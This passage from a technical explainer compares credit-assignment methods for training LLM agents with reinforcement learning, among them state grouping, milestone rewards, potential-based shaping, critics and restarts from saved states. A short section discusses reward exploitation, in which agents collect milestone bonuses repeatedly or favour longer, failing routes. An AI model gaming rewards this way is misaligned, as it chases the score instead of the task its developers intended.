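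The calculations take little time. Feng and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds for grouping the states and 0.53 seconds for calculating the step advantages, together roughly 0.15% of a training iteration of about 363 seconds. (The paper gives less than 0.002%, probably a fraction mistakenly written with a percent sign.) GraphGPO's calculations take 0.13 seconds per iteration, or about 0.04%. Almost all of the time goes into generating the attempts and updating the model, which GRPO also does.

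### What the comparisons assume

Comparing actions taken from the same state requires that states recur and that the program recognises them. Cheng and colleagues tested recognition by inserting random advertisements into WebShop pages, so the same page often had different text on different visits. With up to two advertisements, inserted with a probability of 0.6, success fell from 78.7% to 74.2% when the program matched pages by their exact text. It rose to 78.3% when the program treated two pages as the same state if their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, were more than 95% similar. Recognising states is probably harder in software repair, since two attempts that edit a file slightly differently are in different states from then on, and that difference may matter.

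The opposite error is to merge states that only look alike. Feng and colleagues show an ALFWorld attempt in which the agent must heat an egg and put it on a countertop. The agent visits countertop 1 empty-handed at step 4 and returns with the heated egg at step 10. The countertop's description is identical both times, but at step 10 the agent is one action from success. Matching on the description alone would treat the empty-handed agent as one action from success too, and GraphGPO would then reward going to the countertop without an egg. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by adding the agent's location and what it was holding to each observation.

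Comparing actions taken from the same state is more reliable when the environment is close to deterministic. Suppose a web page loads only one time in ten. If it loads in even one attempt, GraphGPO records a route through the page, and the state before the page appears close to success. The same click also gets a high score when the page loads and a low score when it doesn't. GiGPO is less affected by chance because it averages over the attempts that visited the state, but it needs many visits for that average to be reliable.

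**At least one attempt must succeed.** If all eight fail, GiGPO has only returns of 0 to compare (apart from penalties for invalid commands), and GraphGPO has no goal from which to measure distance. Like GRPO, both then provide no signal. *TIGPO* (2026) describes a case in which an early version of the agent finds a good start but fails, and a later version passes through one of the same states and reaches the goal. GraphGPO never connects the two attempts because it builds a new graph for each batch. TIGPO can connect them because it keeps each task's graph across updates. In a deterministic environment, a recorded route stays valid when the agent changes. Old average returns would be out of date, because they describe how often a previous version of the agent succeeded.

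Matching steps on the current observation alone ignores history. Two agents may be in the same kitchen, one having just arrived and the other having already searched every cupboard. Opening a cupboard is reasonable for the first and a waste of time for the second, but the match compares them directly. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error by comparing scores from GRPO and GiGPO with scores from groups of steps that shared both the current state and recent history. Both methods deviated noticeably, GRPO by much more. However, steps that matched on both were rare and their groups were small, so training on them alone would waste most of the data.

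### Looser and stricter matching

He and colleagues' own method, HGPO, groups steps at several levels of matching. The broadest group contains all steps from the same state. The next contains those that also share the previous state, and so on. HGPO calculates an advantage at each level and takes a weighted average that favours longer shared histories. If it uses two earlier states and the weights grow in equal steps, the three levels have weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. They prove that the bias and variance of this average lie between those of the broadest and strictest groups, but the proof assumes that a longer shared history lowers the bias and raises the variance.

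The history used to match states can be too short or too long. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied how many recent actions and observations had to match before its method treated two states as the same. When only one had to match, training did worse than plain GRPO because the method merged too many different situations. Two or three worked best, but with five, matches became rare and the benefit disappeared.

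Other variants loosen the exact-match requirement. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) found that 30% to 36% of steps in ALFWorld had no exact match throughout training. Instead of using fixed groups, it compares each step with all the others, weighted by how similar their text is. *STAPO* (2026) keeps exact matching for structured observations and uses similarity only for free text. BiPACE groups states by the agent's hidden states, which are the numbers inside its network when it processes each state.

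*TRCA* (2026) compares selected facts, such as the type of page, the chosen product options or the objects the agent holds. This comparison would ignore random advertisements and still distinguish an agent with an egg from one without, but someone has to choose the right facts for each environment. If a group is too small, TRCA sets the step advantage to 0.

*Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) also merges the attempts into a graph, but it bases credit on how central a state is, meaning how many of the shortest routes between other states pass through it. A few wrong matches affect this measure less than they affect a direct comparison of two actions. However, a central state is not always useful, because many of the routes through it may not lead to the goal.

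Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separate two questions that the other variants answer with the same groups. To compare actions, they require an exact match of state and recent history. This leaves 33.7% of steps in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld without a signal, either because they have no match or because all matching steps have the same return. To estimate the value of a state, Fan and Liu accept less exact evidence, including returns from similar states. They then credit each step with the change in estimated value:

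V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Suppose the average return is 0.3 over all attempts at the software repair and 0.5 over those that opened the right file. Opening the file then gets a credit of +0.2 in every attempt that included it, even the failed ones. This difference approximates the advantage defined at the start, and computing it requires no critic or further attempts.

The quality of this credit depends on the value estimates. Fan and Liu calculate several estimates for each state, from shorter and longer matching histories, and weight each by the number of steps behind it divided by the variance of their returns. An estimate from ten steps with a variance of 0.2 has a weight of 50, and one from three steps with a variance of 0.05 has a weight of 60. This rule can give small groups too much weight. For example, three failures in a row have zero variance, so their estimate looks extremely reliable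 even if the agent was just unlucky. A minimum group size and a small constant added to the variance limit this problem but don't remove it.

### Sharing credit between matching steps

SALT, a method by Li and colleagues, starts from GRPO's scores. When steps have the same state, action and result, it replaces their scores with their average. All other steps keep their original scores.

Sullivan and Koller found an averaging effect in GRPO that applies only while attempts are identical from the first token. Comparing actions taken from the same state extends this averaging to matching steps later in an attempt. A good step in a failed attempt can therefore become more likely if enough successful attempts contain the same step. But a sensible step that occurs only in a failed attempt still receives the full penalty.

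SALT adds about 0.15 seconds to each training step. It needs enough attempts to find matches, and with groups of four attempts it did slightly worse than GRPO. In AppWorld, Li and colleagues had to match by embedding similarity, with a threshold of 0.8.

Search agents' actions are even simpler to match. In *TAPO*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about images by searching for the image, zooming in on part of it or searching for text. They argue that a tool call's parameters almost entirely determine what it is looking for, so similar calls deserve similar credit even if the surrounding attempts differ. At a moderate similarity threshold of about 0.5, more than half of the failed attempts contained at least one call that resembled a call in a successful attempt at the same question.

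TAPO reduces the penalty on these calls:

new advantage = min(A + β × similarity × coverage × A⁺, 0)

Here A is the failed attempt's advantage, A⁺ is the average advantage of the successful attempts with a matching call, coverage is the share of successful attempts that contain such a call, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose A is −0.58, A⁺ is +1.73, the similarity is 0.9 and one of two successful attempts made the call. With β = 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.73 ≈ 0.39, and the new advantage is −0.19. With β = 1, the sum would be positive, so the cap sets it to 0. The correction takes up 0.06% of training time. (An unrelated method with the same name, from Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), trains agents to predict the environment's next reply, in failed and successful attempts alike.)

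Because of the cap, TAPO can avoid penalizing a good step in a failed trajectory but can never reinforce it. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) goes further by adding credit to the returns of failed steps that resemble successful ones before GiGPO compares them. The return of such a step can then exceed its group's average.

Dong and colleagues justify their correction by saying that GRPO ignores the successes a tool call could have led to. This is true of a single failed attempt, but not on average over many attempts. Reducing the penalties while keeping the rewards raises an action's average signal. In the earlier example, action A led to success 40% of the time and B 10% of the time. If TAPO cancelled every penalty on both, their average signals would rise from +0.15 and −0.15 to +0.30 and +0.075, so training would reinforce the worse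 action too. Coverage limits this problem somewhat, since B would appear in only a fifth of the successful attempts and would usually get a smaller correction or none. But a match with a successful attempt shows only that a step is compatible with success, which is also true of many useless steps.

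## Rewarding progress at each step

Comparing attempts requires at least two that share a state or a similar step. If a developer can measure progress directly, one failed attempt is enough to reward good steps. The agent earns a reward for each step that brings it nearer to success and keeps it even if it fails later. But nobody knows the agent's real chance of success along the way, so every such method uses a substitute that is easier to measure.

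### Milestones set by hand

The simplest measure of progress is a list of events that usually lead to success. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that could search Wikipedia once before answering a question. A search that ran without an error earned 0.2, and results that contained an accepted answer earned another 0.5. The final response earned 0.5 for containing an accepted answer, 1.0 for matching one exactly, and up to 0.4 for correct formatting. An agent that found the right page but misread it still received 0.7 for its search.

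Earlier methods often added such rewards to the final score and gave every step the total. Zeng and colleagues instead credited the search with its own reward plus a share of the outcome. Their agent ran the tool successfully every time and answered 50% of the questions exactly. The baselines, which scored whole attempts, reached 20% to 30% and often stopped using the tool.

The reward for finding the answer depends only on a text match, though, so a search may earn it by retrieving an unrelated page that happens to contain "2" or "London". *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a method with a more demanding check, StepSearch. It rewards a search for making the retrieved documents more similar to a reference set of evidence, and subtracts a penalty for repeating earlier results. This requires someone to supply the reference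 evidence for every training question.

### Milestones learned from successes

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADMIRE, a method for training agents that operate a phone through its screen. When one of the agent's attempts succeeds, a language model turns it into a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked", and revises the list when a later attempt finds a better route. A program then compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list and counts the milestone as reached if the two texts are similar enough.

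In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward. In a failed attempt, every step earns k/K, where K is the number of milestones and k is how many the attempt reached. Steps that reach a milestone also earn a bonus.

Suppose the milestones for the software repair are opening the right file, reproducing the bug, editing the right function and submitting the fix, and the agent has to reach them in order. The failed repair reaches only the first two, so its submission doesn't count. All its steps earn 0.5 because it reached half the milestones, and the first two steps also earn a bonus. The good steps score higher than the wrong edit, as they should. But the wrong edit still earns 0.5, twice what it would earn in an attempt that reached only one milestone.

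On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, ADMIRE raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 32.8% to 44.0%, compared with 39.7% for training on the outcome alone. On the hardest tasks, the rates were 14.3% before training, 9.5% with outcome rewards and 19.0% with ADMIRE, but these could reflect just three, two and four successes out of 21 tasks. For this model, milestones written by people did almost as well as learned ones, averaging 52.2% against 52.6% over two benchmarks.

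Of the parts that Zheng and colleagues removed or changed, the k/K reward in failed attempts mattered most. Every step of an attempt gets the same k/K reward, so much of the benefit may have come from ranking failed attempts against each other, and less from separating good steps from bad ones within an attempt.

ADMIRE checks the agent's actions but not their results. If the milestone is opening a particular contact's page, opening the wrong contact's page may be similar enough to count. ADMIRE can also overlook real progress, because an agent that finds a valid new route gets no credit for it until an attempt by that route succeeds.

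### Collecting rewards without finishing

Milestone rewards can also give a failed attempt a high total reward. If the coding agent earned 0.3 every time it reproduced the bug, reproducing it four times would earn 1.2, more than the reward of 1 for a successful repair. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts and delay the end of a task.

Giving each bonus only once prevents the repetition, but it can still change which strategy is best. Suppose a careful route collects 0.6 in milestone bonuses and succeeds 30% of the time, while a direct route collects none and succeeds 60% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success, the careful route averages 0.9 and the direct one 0.6, so training favours the route that fails more often.

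*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* argues that each added reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that dense step rewards can lead to such exploitation or make agents avoid tools. They consider training more stable when the outcome takes priority and the agent has a tight limit on its actions. ADMIRE shrinks its milestone rewards as training goes on, though leaving them at full strength did no harm in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

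### Step rewards that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids this problem. The developer chooses any function Φ(s), called the potential, that gives each state a number. Φ might be the share of milestones reached so far. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

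With this reward, called potential-based shaping, the best policy for the original task remains the best. An agent that steps forward and back gains some potential and then loses it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy look best.

The guarantee has a price. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards from step t to the end add up to

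[Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + [Φ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(s_T)] = Φ(end) − Φ(sₜ)

The intermediate potentials cancel, and the guarantee requires the final potential to be zero, so only −Φ(sₜ) remains. The result is the same with discounting if the shaping reward and the return use the same γ, a condition that *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states explicitly.

This amount is the same for every action available in sₜ, so it works only as a baseline. It can make the updates less noisy if Φ is close to the state's true value, but it doesn't change the difference between a good action and a bad one.

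*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the matching result for whole attempts, which is that shaping lowers the expected total by the average potential of the starting state under any policy. All attempts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so this constant cancels. Adding potential-based rewards to the final score therefore has no effect on plain GRPO.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* reaches a similar conclusion for algorithms that learn action values. A learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial action values are based on the potential. The potential thus acts as an initial guess, which experience then corrects.

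A developer can give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026) keeps the final potential, so an attempt that runs out of steps still earns λΦ(s_T) for the state of its files, where λ sets the size of the progress reward. A complete solution that the agent never submitted can earn all of λ. Any attempt that passes the final check earns 1 + λ, which is more than any failure earns, but a policy that solves fewer tasks can still have a higher average reward. If λ is 0.5, a policy that solves 40% of tasks and gets 10% of the way on the rest averages 0.63, while one that solves 30% and gets 90% of the way on the rest averages about 0.77.

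### Crediting each step with its own change

An algorithm can single out good steps by crediting each step only with its own change in potential, not with the changes that follow. The next table compares the two choices for the failed repair, using the agent's true chances of success as the potential: 0.30 at the start, then 0.50, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05, and 0 at the end.

| Step | Own change | Sum of shaping rewards from this step on |
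|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the right file | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| 2. Reproduces the bug | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| 3. Edits the wrong function | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| 4. Runs an irrelevant test | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 5. Submits the fix | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The final reward is 0, so the last column is also the whole training signal under potential-based shaping. This signal penalizes reproducing the bug ten times as much as submitting the bad fix, but it is still right on average. After reproducing the bug, the agent succeeds 70% of the time and receives 1 − 0.50 = +0.50, and fails 30% of the time and receives −0.50. The mean is +0.20, which is the step's advantage. Crediting the step with its own change in value gives +0.20 in every attempt, including this one.

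That precision depends entirely on the potential. Suppose Φ rises from 0.10 to 0.40 when the irrelevant test passes, because passing tests usually accompany good repairs. The own-change credits for the last two steps become +0.30 and −0.40, and training on them teaches the agent to run irrelevant tests. Under potential-based shaping, the same error doesn't teach this, because the signal for running the test also includes the drop at submission and is still 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10.

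*PGPO* (2026) combines a potential difference with returns like those in GiGPO. The other methods in this section differ mainly in where they get their estimate of progress.

### Learned critics

PPO's critic is a learned estimate of progress. The difference in its predictions before and after a step, δₜ, is the own-change credit plus any immediate reward. PPO usually combines these differences by generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

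Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later differences count (it is unrelated to the λ in Tev). At λ = 0, each step gets only its own change. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate values cancel as before, leaving the return minus V(sₜ), as in the last column of the table. GAE therefore covers the range between these two choices.

Even with a perfect critic, λ determines whether the good steps in this attempt gain or lose probability. At λ = 0.5, opening the right file receives +0.14 and reproducing the bug receives −0.12, because the wrong edit comes immediately after it. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the two steps receive −0.24 and −0.46. A low λ reduces the effect of later mistakes on these steps but relies heavily on the critic, while a high λ relies on the result of this one attempt.

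The critic learns its predictions from final scores. While the agent almost always fails, the critic can fit the data well by predicting a value near zero everywhere, so the differences between its predictions are near zero too. Later, the critic may learn to rely on signs that merely accompany success. If most successful repairs include a passing test, the critic may raise its prediction after any passing test, including the irrelevant one at step 4.

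Results for critics are mixed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier results on ALFWorld in which PPO, which uses a critic, succeeded on 54.4% of tasks and GRPO on 72.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80.4% against 77.6%. In Li, Chen and colleagues' survey, studies that compared the two on research agents generally found that GRPO needed fewer updates and PPO was more stable on long, noisy tasks, though the final quality was often similar.

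### Measuring how predictable the answer has become

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic with a frozen copy of the model from before training. Its agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents, opening them and looking for text inside. The correct answer is known during training, so a program can measure the probability that the frozen model would write it, given everything the agent has seen so far. That probability should rise when a tool call finds useful evidence.

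After k tool calls, the program calculates ℓₖ, the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer. A value of −4.9 corresponds to a typical probability of less than 1% per token, and −0.1 to about 90%. The remaining gap and the value of the state are

dₖ = −ℓₖ + ε

Vₖ = log(d₀ / dₖ)

where ε is a small constant, 0.1 in training, that keeps the gap above zero. The credit for a tool call is the change in value:

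δₖ = Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁ = log(dₖ₋₁ / dₖ)

A call that halves the gap earns a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, however large the gap was. Tao and colleagues chose this form because the same absolute reduction can be a large or small share of the remaining uncertainty. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half of it, while going from 5.1 to 5.0 removes almost none.

The credits over an attempt add up to log(d₀ / d_T), so only the first and last states affect the total. An agent therefore can't increase the total with redundant searches. However, TRACE credits each call with its own change and doesn't set the final value to zero, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply.

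A search may only produce a list of links, and the answer becomes predictable when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore spreads credit over a window of K = 3 calls:

cₖ = (δₖ + 0.8δₖ₊₁ + 0.64δₖ₊₂) / 2.44

Near the end of an attempt, the window is shorter and the divisor smaller. If the window includes the last tool call, TRACE also adds 2 × 0.8ⁿ × A. Here A is the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt and n counts the steps to the final answer, starting at 1 for the last call. The sum is the turn credit, and the signal for every token of the call is

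A + 0.2 × turn credit

In one failed attempt, the question asked which of two fear-themed activities comes later in the alphabet, and the correct answer was "Leap of Faith". After three calls, the frozen model assigned that answer a high probability. On the fifth call, the agent looked for the phrase "loft drop trust exercise" and matched the text of its own earlier query. It then gave that phrase as its answer. The first column of figures comes from Tao and colleagues, and the others follow from their formulas.

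| Tool call | One-step credit | Three-call credit | Signal if two of eight attempts succeed | Signal if all eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.47 | +1.04 | −0.37 | +0.21 |
| 2 | +0.13 | +0.54 | −0.47 | +0.11 |
| 3 | +1.49 | −0.66 | −0.83 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −2.15 | −1.15 | −0.43 |
| 5 | −4.83 | −4.83 | −1.73 | −0.97 |

The one-step credits separate the useful calls from the mistake more clearly than the final signals do. The third call brought the answer closer than any other call did, but its window includes the mistake two calls later, so it loses probability whether two of the eight attempts succeed or all eight fail with the same reward. If two succeed, the first call is also penalized, though less than under GRPO (−0.58). If all eight fail with the same reward, A is zero and the first two calls gain probability, whereas GRPO would make no update from that group.

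The table probably overstates the credits the agent received in training. Tao and colleagues also report a one-step credit of +6.39. With ε = 0.1, that credit would require an average log-probability below −59, so the published examples seem to use a smaller ε. With smaller credits, good calls in a failed attempt would be even less likely to outweigh a negative A.

Tao and colleagues trained on synthetic questions that required evidence from at least two documents, with eight attempts per question and up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The averages cover BrowseComp-Plus, which tests long searches in a fixed collection of documents, and three benchmarks on the open web. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates by whole responses instead of by tokens.

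| Training | 4B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B model, average | 30B model, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

TRACE raised the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 7.2 to 35.6, but plain GRPO reached 30.0, so finer credit accounts for 5.6 of the 28.4 points gained. For the larger model, TRACE beat GRPO by 6.2 points and GSPO by 2.9.

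Tao and colleagues also varied parts of the method on the smaller model. These were single training runs, so small differences mean little:

- **Form of the credit.** Plain differences in log-probability reached 32.4. Dividing each difference by the remaining gap reached 34.6, and the log-ratio reached 35.5.
- **Window.** Without the progress credit, the score was 30.0. Moderate windows reached 34.7 and 35.6, but the longest fell to 28.9, below GRPO.
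- **Weight of the turn credit.** Scores rose from 33.6 to 35.6 as the weight went from 1 to 3, then fell to 31.1 at the highest setting. This scale doesn't match the weight of 0.2 in the listed settings. The difference matters, because at a weight of 1 the first call in the failed attempt above would receive +0.46 instead of −0.37.
- **Frozen model.** Using a copy from step 200 of training gave 36.1, about the same as the original model.

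The longest window probably did badly because, as in the example, it penalizes useful calls for a mistake that came after them.

TRACE can give credit to a step that only looks useful, because a step can make the right answer easier to predict without providing evidence for it. In one successful attempt, the agent had to work out which of two airlines fitted a description. Nearly all the credit went to a search that returned the right airline's page. The airline's name alone would make the answer easier to predict, even if the page contained no evidence for it.

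The method can also penalize reasonable checks. In three of the five failures that Tao and colleagues examined, the largest penalty fell on a text search that returned "No matches". In one case the agent searched an incomplete page for the surname "Bush" and concluded that nobody in the group had that name. The agent's error was this conclusion, and the search itself was harmless. But the frozen model also assigned the correct answer a lower probability after reading "No matches", so the search received a score of −4.05.

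The answers have to be short and known in advance. Many different patches can fix the same bug, so the probability of one reference patch would be a poor measure of progress in software repair. Tao and colleagues suggest using signals from running the code instead.

### Judging actions in hindsight

Another way to score a step is to compare how likely the action was with how likely it looks once the outcome is known. If successful attempts contain an action more often than the policy chooses it, the action probably helped. For rewards of 1 and 0 without discounting, Bayes' rule makes this exact:

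P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

In the failed repair, reproducing the bug would have a ratio of 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4, and the wrong edit would have a ratio of 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14, so the true ratio would identify both the good step and the mistake.

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, estimates this ratio with the agent's own language model. It adds the successful final state to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action. The model doesn't have to generate any new text, and the step takes about 8.3% of training time. HCAPO divides each action's score by the average score in the same attempt, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies it by the discounted final reward. It then compares the results within the group and adds them to GRPO's advantage.

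In a failed attempt, the final reward is 0, so HCAPO scores every step 0 regardless of its ratio, and good steps get the same score as mistakes. Its benefit comes from separating useful steps from redundant ones in successful attempts.

On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. On WebShop, it succeeded on 73.8%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO and 72.8% for GiGPO. Attempts in WebShop also became shorter, averaging about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the hindsight scores, but the discount factor of 0.95 that HCAPO applies to the final reward would also encourage shorter attempts.

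HCAPO's estimate can favour routine actions. The denominator of the true ratio is the action's probability before the outcome was known, but HCAPO uses the average for other steps in the attempt instead. Suppose the agent is almost certain to open a door, whether or not it is given the outcome. The true ratio is 1, but HCAPO gives the action extra credit because its probability is above average. A surprising action that decided the task may score lower because the model still assigns its wording a low probability.

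Tan and colleagues noticed a related problem in ALFWorld. The model readily rated cleaning an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to the earlier steps of walking to it or opening a container. Averaging each step's score with that of the next step raised the success rate from 91.4% to 96.9% for the larger model and made almost no difference for the smaller one.

### Language models as step judges

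A language model can also serve as a process reward model by reading the record of an attempt and grading each step, with or without special training. This requires no successful attempt for comparison and no known answer, so in principle the model could grade the steps of the failed repair.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges on the attempts in AgentProcessBench, with the same three labels as the human annotators. The best judge, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before it answers, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. The best open model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, matched it on 68.5%.

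These scores are less impressive than they look, because most steps in the benchmark are labeled correct. Going by the label shares, a judge that called every step correct would match roughly 63% of the labels, and eight of the 11 open models scored lower.

Finding the first mistake was harder. The best judge identified it, or correctly found that there was none, in 65.8% of attempts, and the best open model did so in 52.0%. Judges did worse on long attempts, where agents most need help with credit assignment. In the longest quarter of attempts, their accuracy at finding the first mistake fell by about 11 to 22 percentage points, and their accuracy on single steps fell by 4 to 13.

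Fan and colleagues examined the errors of the best judge overall and the best open judge. Both labelled too many steps correct, and the open judge did so more often. Neutral steps were the hardest to judge, and both often labelled them correct. One reason is that the value of an exploratory step may depend on what the agent does with the result. Judges also missed small factual errors in long texts, and they missed cases where the agent repeated a failed action without changing its approach.

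These judges raise the scores of some steps more than others, and training makes the agent take the overrated steps more often. Subtracting an average doesn't correct this, because it only removes a bias that is the same for every step. In the failed repair, a judge that accepted a convincing explanation for the wrong edit might not give a negative score until the submission, two steps too late.

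Judges can still be useful for choosing between finished attempts. Fan and colleagues had several models pick one of eight attempts at each GAIA task. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode picked by predicted success alone, 56.6% of the chosen answers were correct. When it used the step labels to choose among the attempts it predicted would succeed, 64.2% were correct. The benefit depended on the error-propagation rule that the human annotators also followed. Without that rule, this judge's result fell to 50.9%.

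Training also improves judges. Fan and colleagues trained one with GRPO on 800 labelled attempts, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Those 200 came from the same four benchmarks, so the judge may be less accurate on other tasks.

Such scores have had uneven results as training rewards for agents. On AndroidWorld, Zheng and colleagues compared ADMIRE with step-by-step scores from a model. The 3-billion-parameter agent reached 27.5% with the step scores and 26.7% with outcome rewards alone. The 7-billion-parameter agent did worse with the step scores, reaching 36.2% compared with 39.7% for outcome rewards alone.

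## Restarting from, or relabelling, a failed trajectory

Milestones, critics and judges are proxies for the agent's real chance of success. A developer who can save the state of the environment can measure that chance directly, as Shen and colleagues did for failed coding attempts. The developer has the agent attempt the rest of the task several times from the restored state just before a step, and several times from the state just after it. The difference between the two success rates is an estimate of what the step contributed.

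### What it takes to measure one step

In the failed repair, reproducing the bug raises the agent's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.70. Suppose the developer runs eight continuations from each state and sees four successes before the step and six after it. The estimated gain is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, but its standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 8) ≈ 0.24

Luck could easily produce a difference of that size. The developer needs about 46 continuations from each state for the true gain of 0.20 to be two standard errors from zero. The wrong edit is much easier to detect because it cuts the chance from 0.70 to 0.10, a drop of about three standard errors with eight continuations from each state.

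The state after one step is the state before the next, so the five-step repair needs five sets of continuations. That means 40 runs with eight continuations per state, or 230 runs with 46 per state. If a longer attempt lasts 50 steps and every continuation also stops at step 50, eight continuations from the state before each step add 10,200 steps, or 204 times the length of the original attempt.

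Restarting is simplest in mathematics, where the model can resume a solution by reading the text so far. Zhang describes VinePPO, which replaces PPO's critic with the average result of several such continuations and outperformed PPO on two mathematics benchmarks. However, *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, a 2026 paper, reports that 9% to 23% of credit estimates disagreed between two runs of identical batches of requests. Having the model reread the text, instead of resuming from its saved internal state, caused further disagreement. Those extra errors averaged about zero, so they matter little over many steps, but a single continuation gives an unreliable estimate of any one step's credit.

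### What a saved state adds to a log

Zhang proves two results about this kind of evidence. First, if two actions start from the same restored state, and the same agent finishes both attempts under the same step limit and scoring, the average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the actions. Second, if the alternative action is drawn at random from the agent's usual choices, that difference is the first action's advantage. The estimate holds only for the agent that finishes the attempts. For example, a debugger trace that is useless to a weak agent may earn credit if a stronger agent finishes the attempt.

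Without a restored state, a text log can leave even the sign of a step's contribution undetermined. Zhang's example uses an abstract hidden variable, which could be a status light on an upload page. The light is on half the time. The agent sees it, but the log leaves it out. The agent uses tool A when the light is on and tool B when it is off, and every upload succeeds. At least two explanations fit this log:

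| Explanation | Tool | Light on | Light off | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Works | Works | 100% |
| 1 | B | Fails | Works | 50% |
| 2 | A | Works | Fails | 50% |
| 2 | B | Works | Works | 100% |

Tool A is 50 points better than tool B under explanation 1 and 50 points worse under explanation 2. The log fits both explanations because the agent never uses tool B with the light on or tool A with the light off, and longer logs would not help. Running both tools from saved states would soon show which explanation is correct.

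The example depends on the agent reacting to something that the log omits. If the log contains everything the model read, hidden facts can influence its choice only through the log, so comparing many attempts with identical logs is sound. But long attempts seldom have identical logs, so most methods match attempts on only part of the text.

### Useful steps in an expert's failures

Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, used restarts to recover good steps from another model's failed attempts. Their expert, GPT-4, solved only about 35% of the training tasks in WebShop. A common method is to train a smaller model to imitate the expert's successes, let it attempt the tasks, add its own successes to the training data and repeat. When the smaller model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed remained unsolved.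 Yet in some of its failed attempts at these tasks, GPT-4 had sensibly moved to the next page of results, while the smaller model tended to buy something from the first page.

Their method, EEF, restarts the smaller agent at evenly spaced points along each expert trajectory, with one run from each point per round of training. In the experiments there were five points. A simplified case has a failed expert trajectory of 12 steps and three restart points:

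| The smaller agent starts | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | Fails | |
| After step 3 | Succeeds | Keep steps 1–3 |
| After step 6 | Fails | Reject steps 4–6 |
| After step 9 | Succeeds | Keep steps 7–9 as a recovery |

This gives two training examples. The first is the expert's steps 1–3 followed by the agent's own successful finish. The second is steps 7–9 followed by the agent's finish from there. The agent still reads steps 1–6 in the second example but is not trained to produce them, so it learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. If several successful routes lead from the same state, EEF keeps the one with the fewest expert steps. EEF uses at most one recovery from each expert trajectory.

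In one failed attempt to find a black wall lamp for less than $100, GPT-3.5 opened a table lamp's page by mistake, then went back to search again. The smaller agent could complete this task from the beginning but failed when it started from the table lamp's page, so it had not learned to go back.

The trained agents differ in the same way. When asked for a memory-foam loveseat, the agent trained only on successes bought a fabric one from the first page, while the EEF agent clicked "next" and found a match on page two. When asked for a red gaming chair, both agents opened the same black chair's page. The agent trained only on successes bought it, while the EEF agent found no red option and went back. In the earlier GiGPO example, going to the next page got the lowest score because that attempt failed. EEF can keep such a click if the agent succeeds when restarted from the next page.

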